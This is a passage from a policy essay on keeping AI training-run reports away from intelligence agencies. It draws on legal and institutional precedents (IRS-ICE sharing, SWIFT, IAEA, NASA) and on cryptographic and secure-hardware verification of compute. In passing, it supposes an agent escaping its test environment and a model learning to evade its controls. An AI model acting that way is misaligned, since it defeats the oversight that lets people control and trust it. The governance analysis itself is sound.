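The courts disagreed about the programme. In May 2025 a federal judge in Washington refused to block the agreement because its terms matched the exception, and an appeals court upheld that decision in February 2026. Another judge in the same courthouse halted the sharing in November 2025 after examining what the IRS had done. The code requires the requesting agency to supply the person's address, and many of ICE's requests had lacked a proper one. In February 2026 the second judge put the number of unlawful disclosures at about 42,700. That month, a judge in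 Massachusetts also barred ICE from using the data.

Section 6103 names the purposes for which tax information can be disclosed, requires records of disclosures, and is backed by prison terms and damages, yet the IRS still gave out tens of thousands of addresses that a court found it should have withheld. The people suing could at least rely on the law's text, and the judge could count the violations from the IRS's records. A company that objected to a transfer under section 705(d) would have much less to rely on.

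The remedy also came months after ICE had received the addresses. A court can order an agency to stop using a laboratory's training schedule, but analysts who have read it will still know what it says.

### The barrier before September 2001

The old barrier that supporters of intelligence use cite as a precedent failed in the opposite way, by limiting sharing too much. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 let the FBI wiretap suspected foreign agents without meeting the standard for an ordinary criminal wiretap. To stop prosecutors from using the Act to get around that standard, the Justice Department restricted contact between intelligence and criminal investigators, and in 1995 it wrote formal procedures for that contact. The 9/11 Commission found that officials misunderstood and misapplied the procedures almost at once. Many came to believe that they could share less than the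 rules allowed.

In late August 2001 the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a member of al-Qaeda, was in the United States. An analyst at headquarters told a criminal investigator in New York that he could not join the search, because part of the information came from intelligence. The investigator warned in an email that someone would die one day. On 11 September Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

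The commission concluded that the rules had not required excluding the investigator, since the NSA had already approved passing its information to him. It is unclear whether he would have found Mihdhar in time. The FBI had given the search to one inexperienced agent and did not treat it as urgent. The CIA had also known since early 2000 that Mihdhar had an American visa but had not made sure that the FBI knew, and the 1995 procedures did not cause that failure. Congress loosened the legal standard in October 2001, and the following year a special appeals court held that the 1978 act had never required such a barrier.

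This is a serious objection to the strong firewall in the table, because severe penalties would encourage the same caution. An official who risks five years in prison for a wrongful transfer, and nothing for a missed warning, will usually refuse to share. The law could protect officials who make an honest mistake after asking for a ruling. It could also state that the firewall does not stop intelligence agencies from sending warnings to the safety office. A published rule and a lawyer on call would have made the FBI analyst less likely to get the rule wrong.

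### Limits that outsiders cannot read

A company can rely on a limit only if it knows what the limit is. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer that lets the government test a model before release is supposed to get terms on how officials may use that access. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework would contain these terms and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting in August then agreed to the arrangement. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participants can see the details, so other companies, researchers and allied governments don't know what they are.

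The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It sought the framework, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the legal basis, but not the classified tests or the score at which a model becomes covered. In its complaint, it argued that courts cannot review action they cannot identify, and that companies left out of the arrangement cannot know why. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and has not earned blind trust.

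The National Cyber Director's office first replied that it had limited resources and would need more than 20 days. In September the nonprofit narrowed its request. On 30 October the office refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of what it withheld, which comes to 30 records and 60 pages:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited national security, the 2015 information-sharing act, and the privileges that protect internal advice and presidential communications.
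- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the only record the government offered on the legal basis. It cited the same privileges.
- The other 28 records are mostly emails telling AI laboratories which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model. The government cited national security, the 2015 act and commercial confidentiality.

Some of these grounds look open to challenge. The national-security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but in August an unnamed official told reporters the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it afterwards, or classified only part of it. A judge might also question whether a finished text the government has shown to outside companies counts as internal advice. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

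The emails about trusted partners are the closest parallel to training-run reports. According to the index, the names came from confidential customer lists that someone, presumably the laboratories, gave to the National Cyber Director's office for national-security purposes. The White House therefore already holds information about who buys advanced AI, similar to the customer details BIS wanted from cloud providers. Those customers cannot read the terms that govern how officials may use their names.

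The 2015 act that the government relies on bars the public release of information that companies share under it, but it also limits how agencies may use that information. If it covers the customer lists, officials may use them only for the purposes named in the act. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government accepts this limit.

Participating companies are better placed because they can read the terms, but they may still be unable to enforce them. The White House stated in the order that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company would need to sue under a contract or another law.

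A foreign laboratory deciding whether to rent American chips has less information. It has no reason to lower its estimate of the chance of harmful reuse, *q* in the earlier illustration, because of a limit it has never seen. Officials have a reason to keep the tests secret, since disclosure could help someone cheat, but that reason does not apply to the terms on use.

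## Reports held by regulators, inspectorates and other third parties

A government could also try to reassure laboratories by sending the reports to a body with no intelligence role, such as an AI regulator, a private auditor or an international inspectorate. An intelligence agency that wanted a report would then have to ask for it, steal it or get the same facts elsewhere. The arrangement therefore helps only if the body can refuse requests and keep its files secure.

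| Holder | Who may receive the information | Who checks | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | National AI regulators; foreign regulators with a confidentiality agreement | EU courts | Little experience so far |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Other state bodies and federal agencies, at the state's discretion | The legislature, from yearly anonymised summaries | Little experience so far |
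| Auditors under the White House Accord | A committee of the company's board | The same committee | Companies had until the end of 2026 to hire them |
| US Treasury, holding SWIFT's bank messages | Counter-terrorism authorities, after a logged search | Overseers from SWIFT and the European Commission | Vague requests; slow or uncertain deletion |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Its governing board, for specific facts | The board and the agency's own staff | Leaks; American phone taps |
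| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Member states, for many declarations | A commission that settles confidentiality disputes | A Russian hacking attempt; leaks by former inspectors |
| NASA, holding aviation safety reports | Anyone, once NASA has removed the identities | The person reporting, who gets the identity slip back | Pilots distrusted an earlier scheme run by their regulator |

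### The EU's AI Office

The European Union already requires something close to a training-run report. Under Article 52 of its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large runs well ahead, so the notice can arrive before training starts. The duty took effect in August 2025 and covers models meant for the European market, wherever they are trained. The threshold is a tenth of the one in BIS's proposal for developers, so the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would cross it in about three days instead of 29.

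The notices go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Article 78 requires the Commission, national regulators and others who apply the Act to protect business secrets. They may ask only for what they strictly need, and they must delete it once it no longer serves the purpose they obtained it for. BIS's drafts had no such rule. But the article does not list forbidden uses, and it leaves officials free to exchange information and issue warnings across borders.

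Article 2 of the Act also leaves member states' national-security powers untouched and exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A secret military model would therefore not appear in the AI Office's files. A French security service would keep whatever powers French law gives it to question a laboratory in Paris, but it would find it harder to take the Commission's copy of a notice, because EU law makes the Union's archives inviolable.

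National regulators don't have that immunity, and some are closer to the security services than others. Italy, for example, made its national cybersecurity agency one of its AI regulators. A laboratory that trusts the AI Office might still worry about where it sends copies of the laboratory's reports.

### California and New York

American states have chosen civilian agencies too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger, developers must alert a suitable authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. The largest developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three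 months.

None of this requires notice of a planned training run. The internal-use summaries come closest, because they may cover a powerful model that the public doesn't know exists. The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to see them.

The office or California's attorney general may pass incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. California cannot control what a federal agency does with a report it receives. The permission to share does not mention the internal-use summaries, but BIS could ask a developer for the same facts directly in a survey.

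New York's RAISE Act follows much of California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly supervises banks and insurers. The department already works with federal agencies on money laundering and cybercrime, so developers would want an explicit rule on which AI reports the department may share.

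### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, leaves the safety records with the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page that commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and board oversight. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems.

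Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies are to develop common standards together, but with no government-appointed shared auditor and no single testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, though its measures could later become law.

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates. CNA reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor, form the internal team and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim for the board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

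Under this arrangement, neither intelligence agencies nor safety officials routinely receive copies of anything. If an auditor finds that a model in training has learned to evade its controls, the board hears about it, but a testing body may not. The accord could become a reporting channel if auditors had to send specified types of findings to a safety office. The auditors' independence would then matter more, since the companies choose and pay them.

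Private ownership also does little to keep reports from a government that has legal power over the owner. An agency with the right authority could demand an auditor's files and forbid the auditor to tell anyone.

### How the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT) carries the messages that banks use to order payments abroad. It is a cooperative based in Belgium, and in 2006 it served 7,800 financial institutions, according to Crowell & Moring's *EU Data Protection Authorities Finds Transfer of Financial Data by SWIFT* (2006). It kept identical copies of its records in Europe and the United States.

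After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury served secret subpoenas on SWIFT for the American copy. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the same statute on which BIS later based its cloud proposal. The Treasury secretary, John Snow, described the subpoenas as narrow. But according to his account in Privacy International's *Pulling a Swift one*, SWIFT replied that it could not search for individual people and offered access to all its transaction records, which turned a request about a few suspects into a bulk transfer.

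SWIFT privately negotiated limits under which the Treasury would search the data only for links to terrorism, SWIFT's staff could stop a search, and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton would audit the programme. Critics later objected that Booz Allen was a large US government contractor. Some of the central banks that supervised SWIFT also knew of the programme. The Irish Times' *'Pulling a Swift one' on EU citizens over data transfers*, which describes it as a CIA programme, reports that Ireland's finance minister learned of it only from the press.

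American newspapers exposed the programme in June 2006. President Bush called the disclosure "disgraceful". Belgium's data-protection authority accepted that SWIFT had a legitimate interest in obeying American subpoenas, but found that American law could not justify a "secret, systematic, massive and continuous violation" of European data-protection principles, as translated in Crowell & Moring's *Belgian Data Protection Authority Outlaws Transfer of Banking Records*. The EU's data-protection authorities jointly reached a similar conclusion that November.

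Swift rejected both opinions and said it was "caught in the middle" between Belgian privacy law and American counter-terrorism law. In December, a Belgian prosecutor decided not to take Swift to court.

Europe gained bargaining power on 1 January 2010, when a new SWIFT network began keeping many European messages on European servers, where an American subpoena alone was no longer enough to obtain them. EU governments had signed an interim deal with Washington on 30 November 2009, one day before a new treaty gave the European Parliament the right to veto it. The Parliament rejected the deal on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, according to its *EU/USA agreement* (2010). Its press release, reproduced in Statewatch's *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA*, cited concerns about privacy, proportionality and reciprocity.

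### The 2010 agreement

The two sides signed a second deal on 28 June 2010, and the Parliament approved it in July. Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (2010) sets out a procedure with several points at which somebody can stop the Treasury:

1. The Treasury asks SWIFT for certain categories of data. It must explain why it needs them and keep the request as narrow as possible.
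2. Europol, the EU's police agency, gets a copy and checks that the request meets these conditions. The request becomes binding only when Europol approves it.
3. SWIFT sends the data and logs what it sent. The Treasury must store the data apart from every other database and may not mine them for patterns.
4. An analyst may search for a person only if existing evidence gives reason to believe that the person has a link to terrorism. The analyst must record that link.
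5. Independent overseers, including one chosen by the European Commission, can watch searches as they happen, demand further reasons and block a search.
6. The Treasury may share only what an individual search has turned up, and only for fighting terrorism. It must delete data that no search has extracted within five years.

The agreement limits what officials may use the data for more than it limits which agencies may benefit. A counter-terrorism analyst in an intelligence service may receive a lead, but may not use it to learn about a European company's business plans. If either side ends the agreement, its protections still cover data the United States already holds. Section 705(d) does not clearly provide the same continued protection for old reports.

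### Later audits of the SWIFT agreement

Europol's role in the agreement drew criticism almost at once. Europol's supervisory body inspected the first requests in November 2010 and found them too abstract to show whether the Treasury had kept them narrow. American officials had also given some of the justification orally, so the inspectors could not check it. EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* (2011) reports that Alexander Alvaro, who had steered the agreement through the Parliament, said members felt "betrayed". He also accused Europol of "rubberstamping" the requests, according to EDRi's *SWIFT agreement implementation not respecting data protection safeguards*. But an EU review team that looked at the same early months concluded that both sides had carried out the agreement properly.

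Europol then changed its procedure, and the Treasury put more in writing. Its supporting documents grew from 51 pages in August 2010 to 104 in September 2012, according to the European Commission's *Report on the second joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2012). In the 20 months under review, Europol received 21 requests, asked for more information about three and rejected none. The Treasury may have learned to write acceptable requests, or Europol may have been reluctant to refuse them.

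Europol checks the Treasury's requests for data, but it had a reason to want the data sharing to continue because it is also one of the programme's main beneficiaries. European police can ask the Treasury to search the records on their behalf, and almost half of all the leads in the latest review period went to Europol. A testing body that depended on the NSA's advice could have the same conflict of interest if it had to decide whether the NSA could see a report.

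Europol also could not judge how much data its approvals released. According to a statement quoted in Statewatch's *Transfer of personal financial data by Europol to the United States*, it neither saw SWIFT's data nor knew the amount. The Treasury refused to publish volumes because terrorists might use them to work out which kinds of message it collected. The Europol Joint Supervisory Body was largely satisfied with Europol's checks by 2015, but its *Sixth Activity Report of the Joint Supervisory Body of Europol* (2017) repeats its objection that narrow requests were hard to reconcile with a "massive, regular, data transfer".

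The EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS 2019) found that Europol generally managed the checks well but still accepted much without verifying it. The Treasury justified its requests with its yearly studies of which messages had proved useful, but Europol had not seen those studies. Nobody confirmed that Europol and SWIFT had received matching versions of a request.

The overseers in Washington have a better record. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers December 2018 to November 2021, when analysts made 29,807 searches. The overseers checked every search, questioned 697 and blocked 114, about one in 260, for being too broad. The Treasury does not pass on any result until they have finished checking it.

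Outsiders have less assurance than these figures suggest. The visiting European team examined 20 randomly chosen searches and found nothing wrong. If one search in 100 had been improper, a random sample of 20 would have contained no improper searches about 82% of the time. The Treasury withheld some details of the 20 searches as classified. The team members signed non-disclosure agreements backed by criminal or civil penalties, and the Treasury checked their report for secrets before publication.

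Deletion has been the weakest point. In September 2020 the Treasury discovered that it had kept some raw data, which it had copied to new storage, for more than five years. Analysts had not been able to search this data, and SWIFT's auditors watched the Treasury delete it a week after the discovery. A second problem, still unresolved in 2022, was that search results had no fixed deletion date if they counted as "extracted", which included the many results that analysts look at for a few seconds and never use. The review team got no assurance that the Treasury would ever delete those unused results.

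The agreement also covers only one way of obtaining SWIFT's data. In 2013, the press reported, based on documents from Edward Snowden, that the NSA had separately tapped SWIFT's network. The European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension, but the Commission found no evidence of a breach and kept the agreement in force. The Treasury has since assured European reviewers that no American agency has collected SWIFT's European payment messages outside the agreement, but the reviewers have no power to inspect the NSA to verify this.

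### Whether the SWIFT model would work for training-run reports

A similar agreement on training-run reports might limit American officials to safety uses and let a foreign overseer block access to a file. The overseer's job would be easier in that there would be far fewer reports than bank messages. But it would also be harder, because a safety official would have to read nearly every report, whereas no one reads most of the SWIFT messages in the Treasury's database. The overseer would therefore often step in too late.

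Foreign governments would also have less to bargain with. The United States negotiated over SWIFT because it needed records stored in Europe, but it would not need Europe's consent to get reports from American cloud providers.

The EU's AI Office now holds notices that Washington may want. Article 78 lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. The Commission could offer selected notices in return for limits on how American agencies use reports about European laboratories. The two sides wrote in 2010 that their agreement set no precedent, but they could still copy it. A new agreement would not protect Chinese laboratories unless Beijing negotiated its own.

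### The nuclear and chemical inspectorates

American courts had power over SWIFT because it kept records in the United States. An international inspectorate is harder to compel because its member states give it and its archives legal immunity. The IAEA and the OPCW also employ their own inspectors, whereas UNSCOM borrowed many of its from governments.

Under its standard inspection agreements, the IAEA may not pass what it learns to any other state, but it can give specific facts to its 35-country governing board and to staff who need them for inspections. It classifies its files by sensitivity. A country may reject an individual inspector. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that many countries have accepted, a country may also arrange "managed access", for instance by covering commercially sensitive equipment while still letting inspectors check what they need to.

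Governments can also pass intelligence to inspectorates. In February 1993 the IAEA showed its board American satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, then demanded access to the sites. North Korea objected that the agency was acting on intelligence from its enemy, and the next month it announced that it would leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. It had other reasons to resist, including the fear of exposure. But the dispute shows that when an inspectorate accepts intelligence from a government, the inspected party may come to see it as an arm of that government.

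The IAEA's rules bind its staff much better than its members. Journalists often obtain its restricted reports on Iran on the day the board receives them. In 2004 the Washington Post reported that the United States had listened to telephone calls between the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, and Iranian diplomats. In 2025 Iranian officials accused the agency of helping Israel identify nuclear scientists whom Israel then killed. They did not prove this publicly, and Iran had been in dispute with the agency for two decades. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June.

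The OPCW checks compliance with the treaty that bans chemical weapons. It has three levels of classification, the highest of which is "OPCW Highly Protected", and a country can choose the level for information it supplies. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. During an inspection demanded by another country, the host may log off computers, cover equipment and limit the analysis of samples to testing for banned or controlled chemicals. These measures allow a chemical company to prove that it isn't making nerve agents without revealing its products.

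Despite these rules, member states routinely receive many of one another's declarations, because they joined the treaty to be sure that the others were complying. A government can then show the declarations to its intelligence service. An AI inspectorate that shared reports in the same way would do little to keep them from intelligence services, even if its staff promised to keep them confidential.

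The OPCW also suffered an outside attack and internal leaks. In April 2018 Dutch officials caught four Russian military-intelligence officers in a car park beside its headquarters in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. Internal documents later became public after some inspectors disputed the OPCW's findings on a chemical attack in the Syrian city of Douma. A 2020 investigation concluded that two former inspectors had breached their confidentiality duties.

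An inspectorate might be more dangerous than a national regulator for a laboratory afraid of theft, since it would hold reports from several countries in one place. A laboratory mainly afraid of the NSA would still be better off with an inspectorate, because the NSA would have to break in or obtain a leak to get the reports instead of requesting them from another American office.

### NASA's aviation safety reports

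The US aviation regulator and NASA dealt with a similar problem by removing names from reports. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

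The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that licenses and punishes them, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the scheme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976, and NASA now receives more than 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air-traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

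The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. A NASA analyst may first phone the reporter to clear up a technical point. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing. Before the report enters a public database, NASA removes the names of people and companies and generalises or deletes dates, times and other identifying details. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

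Pilots who report also get some protection from punishment. The FAA's rules bar it from using the reports to punish people, unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will usually waive the penalty for a pilot who reported an unintentional mistake within ten days and meets some other conditions. The scheme therefore blocks the use of reports for enforcement, which is probably the use that most deters AI companies from reporting.

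Removing names from published aviation safety reports protects crews partly because there are so many pilots. If a report describes a crew that misread an approach chart in bad weather, and the description fits 500 flights, a reader who guesses at random has a 1 in 500 chance of picking the right one. Far fewer companies would file reports on training runs. If a report describes a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and only three companies have enough chips, the reader has a 1 in 3 chance. News that one of them has just opened a large data centre may be enough to identify the company.

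Removing more detail would better hide the company's identity, but it would soon make the report useless. A safety official who wants to test a model before release has to know which laboratory is training it, whereas an aviation researcher can learn from a misleading chart without knowing who misread it.

NASA's method would suit reports of AI incidents better than reports on training runs. For example, a neutral body could take a developer's account of an agent that escaped its test environment, question the engineers, and publish an explanation of how the safeguard failed without naming the company. It would still have to delay publication or combine several cases, because an unusual failure can identify the company.

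## Proving compliance without handing over the report's contents

A laboratory could also protect its secrets by not reporting them. Suppose a foreign laboratory rents 60,000 H100s in the United States and uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model over 29 days. If a safety authority's rules apply only above 10^26 FLOP, the authority needs to know only that the run stayed below that threshold. It doesn't need to know who owns the laboratory, which chips it used or the run's timetable.

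The authority could ask for less information. This would be easy and need no new technology, but officials would still have to trust an answer they couldn't check. Alternatively, the laboratory could prove its answer with methods from computer science, although the published demonstrations have been on a far smaller scale than a run this size.

### Collecting less

An authority could replace exact figures with bands. With bands divided at 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the report would list this run as between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, as in the earlier example, an analyst who knows the exact total can estimate that the run cost about $83 million. From the band alone, the estimate would range from $42 million to $139 million. A safety official would lose little, because the size of a run is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

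A higher reporting threshold protects more customers. By the same arithmetic, a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would exempt runs costing between $14 million and $139 million. But officials would then get no reports on models in that range, which become more capable as training methods improve.

Deletion dates limit what a thief or a later government can obtain. At the earlier rate of 60 developers' notices a year, an office that keeps everything will hold 300 after five years, while one that deletes each notice after six months will hold about 30 at any time. Officials need to keep each notice until they finish testing the model, and someone has to check that it is then deleted, which proved difficult with SWIFT's records.

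Officials could also accept danger test results as a pass or a fail. The developer would report that its model scored below the level that triggers a review, without revealing which attacks the model managed. Like the averages that Chaudhry criticised, a pass can hide a rare failure, so the pass mark would have to apply to the model's worst answer as well as its average.

None of these measures hides who is training a model or that the run exists, the two facts an intelligence agency would most want to know. A filer can also misstate a range as easily as an exact figure.

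### Sealed records

A cryptographic commitment lets a laboratory keep its records private while making any later change to them detectable. The laboratory runs a file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing a single letter of the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. The laboratory sends the fingerprint to the authority and keeps the file. If officials later challenge the record, the laboratory shows them the file and they check that it still matches the fingerprint.

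If the file contains only one of three bands, an official could fingerprint all three and see which one matches. The laboratory prevents this by adding a long random number to the file before sealing it.

A commitment stops the laboratory from changing its records later, but doesn't show that they were true. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes tying the records to what the chips did. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would save the part of the model in the chip's memory and record a fingerprint of it. The laboratory would keep a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and copies of the model from various stages. An inspector would pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask for the transcript that explains them. The two sides would check the transcript on a "trusted cluster", a group of machines that both accept, with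 no connection to outside networks. The inspector would see the result of the check but not the data or the model.

Shavit also calculated how many chips an inspector would have to sample. For a company with 100,000 H100s and a threshold of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, the calculation assumes a run twice the size of the threshold, because only snapshots saved after the run passes the threshold count as evidence. Spread over a year, the part above the threshold would occupy about 4,000 chips at full speed, or 4% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in use has a 95% chance of having saved one in the past 30 days. Each sampled chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of providing evidence, and sampling 60 chips a year gives a 90% chance of finding some. To catch a run by the time it reaches the legal threshold, an authority would plan its inspections around a threshold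 half as large.

The method suits a high threshold because smaller runs take many more inspections to find. If the threshold were the size of GPT-3's training run, about 400 times lower, the same company would need about 24,300 inspections a year.

Both sides would have to trust the chips' software and the trusted cluster, and the inspector would need a complete register of who owns which chips. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the necessary security features. Shavit also left open how to check a transcript both efficiently and with provable security.

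Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose moving the fingerprinting from the chips to the data centre's cables. A device at the edge of the site would fingerprint everything that enters or leaves and send only the fingerprints to an auditor. Passive optical splitters would let the operator see every bit the auditor receives, so neither side would have to rely on a processor the other controls. The auditor could later challenge any record, and a separate facility would check it without revealing the record's contents to the auditor.

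The number of challenges needed doesn't depend on the amount of traffic. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. But nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. The device would cover only declared sites, and the design assumes that somebody physically monitors them.

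### Replaying parts of a run

A checker could confirm a transcript by repeating the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed cheaper checks:

1. The laboratory computes a random starting number from fingerprints of its training data. This number fixes the model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data, which makes it very hard to invent a different history that ends in the same model.
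2. The checker tests saved copies of the model on a sample of the data. A model does slightly better on text it has just seen, so each copy should show signs of the data that the transcript says came immediately before it.
3. The checker retrains a few short segments, especially any that look suspicious, and compares the results with the saved copies.

The new tests cost about 1.3% as much as the original training when the checker samples 1% of the data, not counting the cost of retraining segments. For a run that cost $139 million, that would be about $1.8 million.

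Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens, and also examined published copies of other models with up to 1 billion parameters. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, their GPT-2 run used about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 15 million times less than the threshold of 10^26. The method relies on observed patterns and has no mathematical guarantee. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training data in advance.

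The bigger problem for a laboratory that fears its report will be used for intelligence is that the checker sees its data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues left confidentiality to later work, and some of the methods developed since then have handled it better than others.

Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an auditor who repeats a training run gets results that drift from the original even if the trainer was honest. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes a method in which the trainer records its rounding decisions so that the auditor can reproduce them. The auditor still needs the weights, and the method doesn't yet cover training spread across many machines, which any run near 10^26 FLOP would need.

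In *OVIG* (2026), a model's owner publishes the training task and data, a contractor does the training and seals its records, and a committee replays randomly chosen parts. The owner pays only if every part passes. This helps a customer who doubts a contractor, but it doesn't suit a laboratory that wants to keep its data secret, because the data must be published first. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) suits such a laboratory better, because the replay takes place inside secure hardware. The comparison tolerates small numerical differences, so the original training can run on ordinary equipment.

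In a survey of governance methods, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates proofs of training as needing research and development.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The laboratory seals its model and data and rewrites the computation as equations over whole numbers. It then shows that the sealed values satisfy the equations by answering random challenges that false values would almost certainly fail. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and a standard technique reduces checking a sum of about a million terms to 20 short rounds of challenge and answer. The guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions, not on trust in a chip maker.

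Anyone can check such a proof quickly, but producing it takes far longer. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each training step took between 17 and 31 seconds to prove, while a laptop checked the final proof in about 0.2 seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that another system took two to four minutes to prove each step on models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

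Both systems prove a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Training a model from scratch changes every weight, so it would probably take more computation to prove. Even if the proof took 1,000 times as much computation as the training, proving the 29-day run would occupy the laboratory's 60,000 chips for about 79 years.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by having the laboratory prove how the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. An auditor chooses the test questions only after the laboratory has sealed the model, so the laboratory can't tune the model to them. The laboratory then proves what the sealed model scored. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half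 a second. These times are for separate components, so a complete proof could take longer.

The auditor learns nothing about the weights except the score. But the auditor can't tell from the score how much compute the laboratory used, so this method can't show that a run stayed below a threshold. The auditor must also show the laboratory the questions, which would be a problem for a classified test like the one the NSA helps run under Executive Order 14409.

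### Secure hardware

Secure hardware can keep both the test and the model secret. Like an H100 in the mode described earlier, the processor hides its work from the machine's owner. It also signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded, and outsiders can check the signature against the manufacturer's key.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a secure processor to test a model for an auditor who doesn't trust its developer. The auditor uploads the test and the developer uploads the model, both encrypted. The processor runs the test on the model and releases only the overall result, with a signature that ties it to fingerprints of both. The result goes into a public log, and users can later confirm that the model answering them is the one that passed.

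The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of running the model on an ordinary AI chip, but that figure seems to leave out the cost of the secure mode itself. Their own prices for 100,000 tokens are $5.80 in the secure version and $0.12 on the AI chip, a ratio of about 48 to 1. Most of the difference arose because the prototype used general-purpose processors, and they expect a version on secure AI chips to cost as little as five times as much. They also had to compress the model to make it fit, and it scored 51% on a knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed version. A safety authority would want evidence that the compressed copy was as dangerous as the original.

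Secure AI chips can also protect the training itself, but how much they slow it down varies widely between studies. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on four secure chips took almost nine times as long on average, and about 42 times as long for one version of GPT-2. Sending data between chips in larger batches cut that model's slowdown to about three times. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a performance loss of only 10 to 13% on eight newer chips. The two studies used different models and software, so newer chips may explain only part of the gap.

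Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a secure-computing company. They tested a single machine, whereas a large run connects thousands, and they assumed the hardware was secure.

Anyone who relies on secure hardware has to trust its manufacturer. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, that was Amazon, which sells its own AI models. A guarantee from Amazon, Intel or Nvidia might not reassure a foreign laboratory worried about American intelligence, because all three operate under American law. Schnabl and colleagues note that the parties could repeat a test on several manufacturers' hardware. That would make the result more convincing, but a flaw in any one system could then expose the model.

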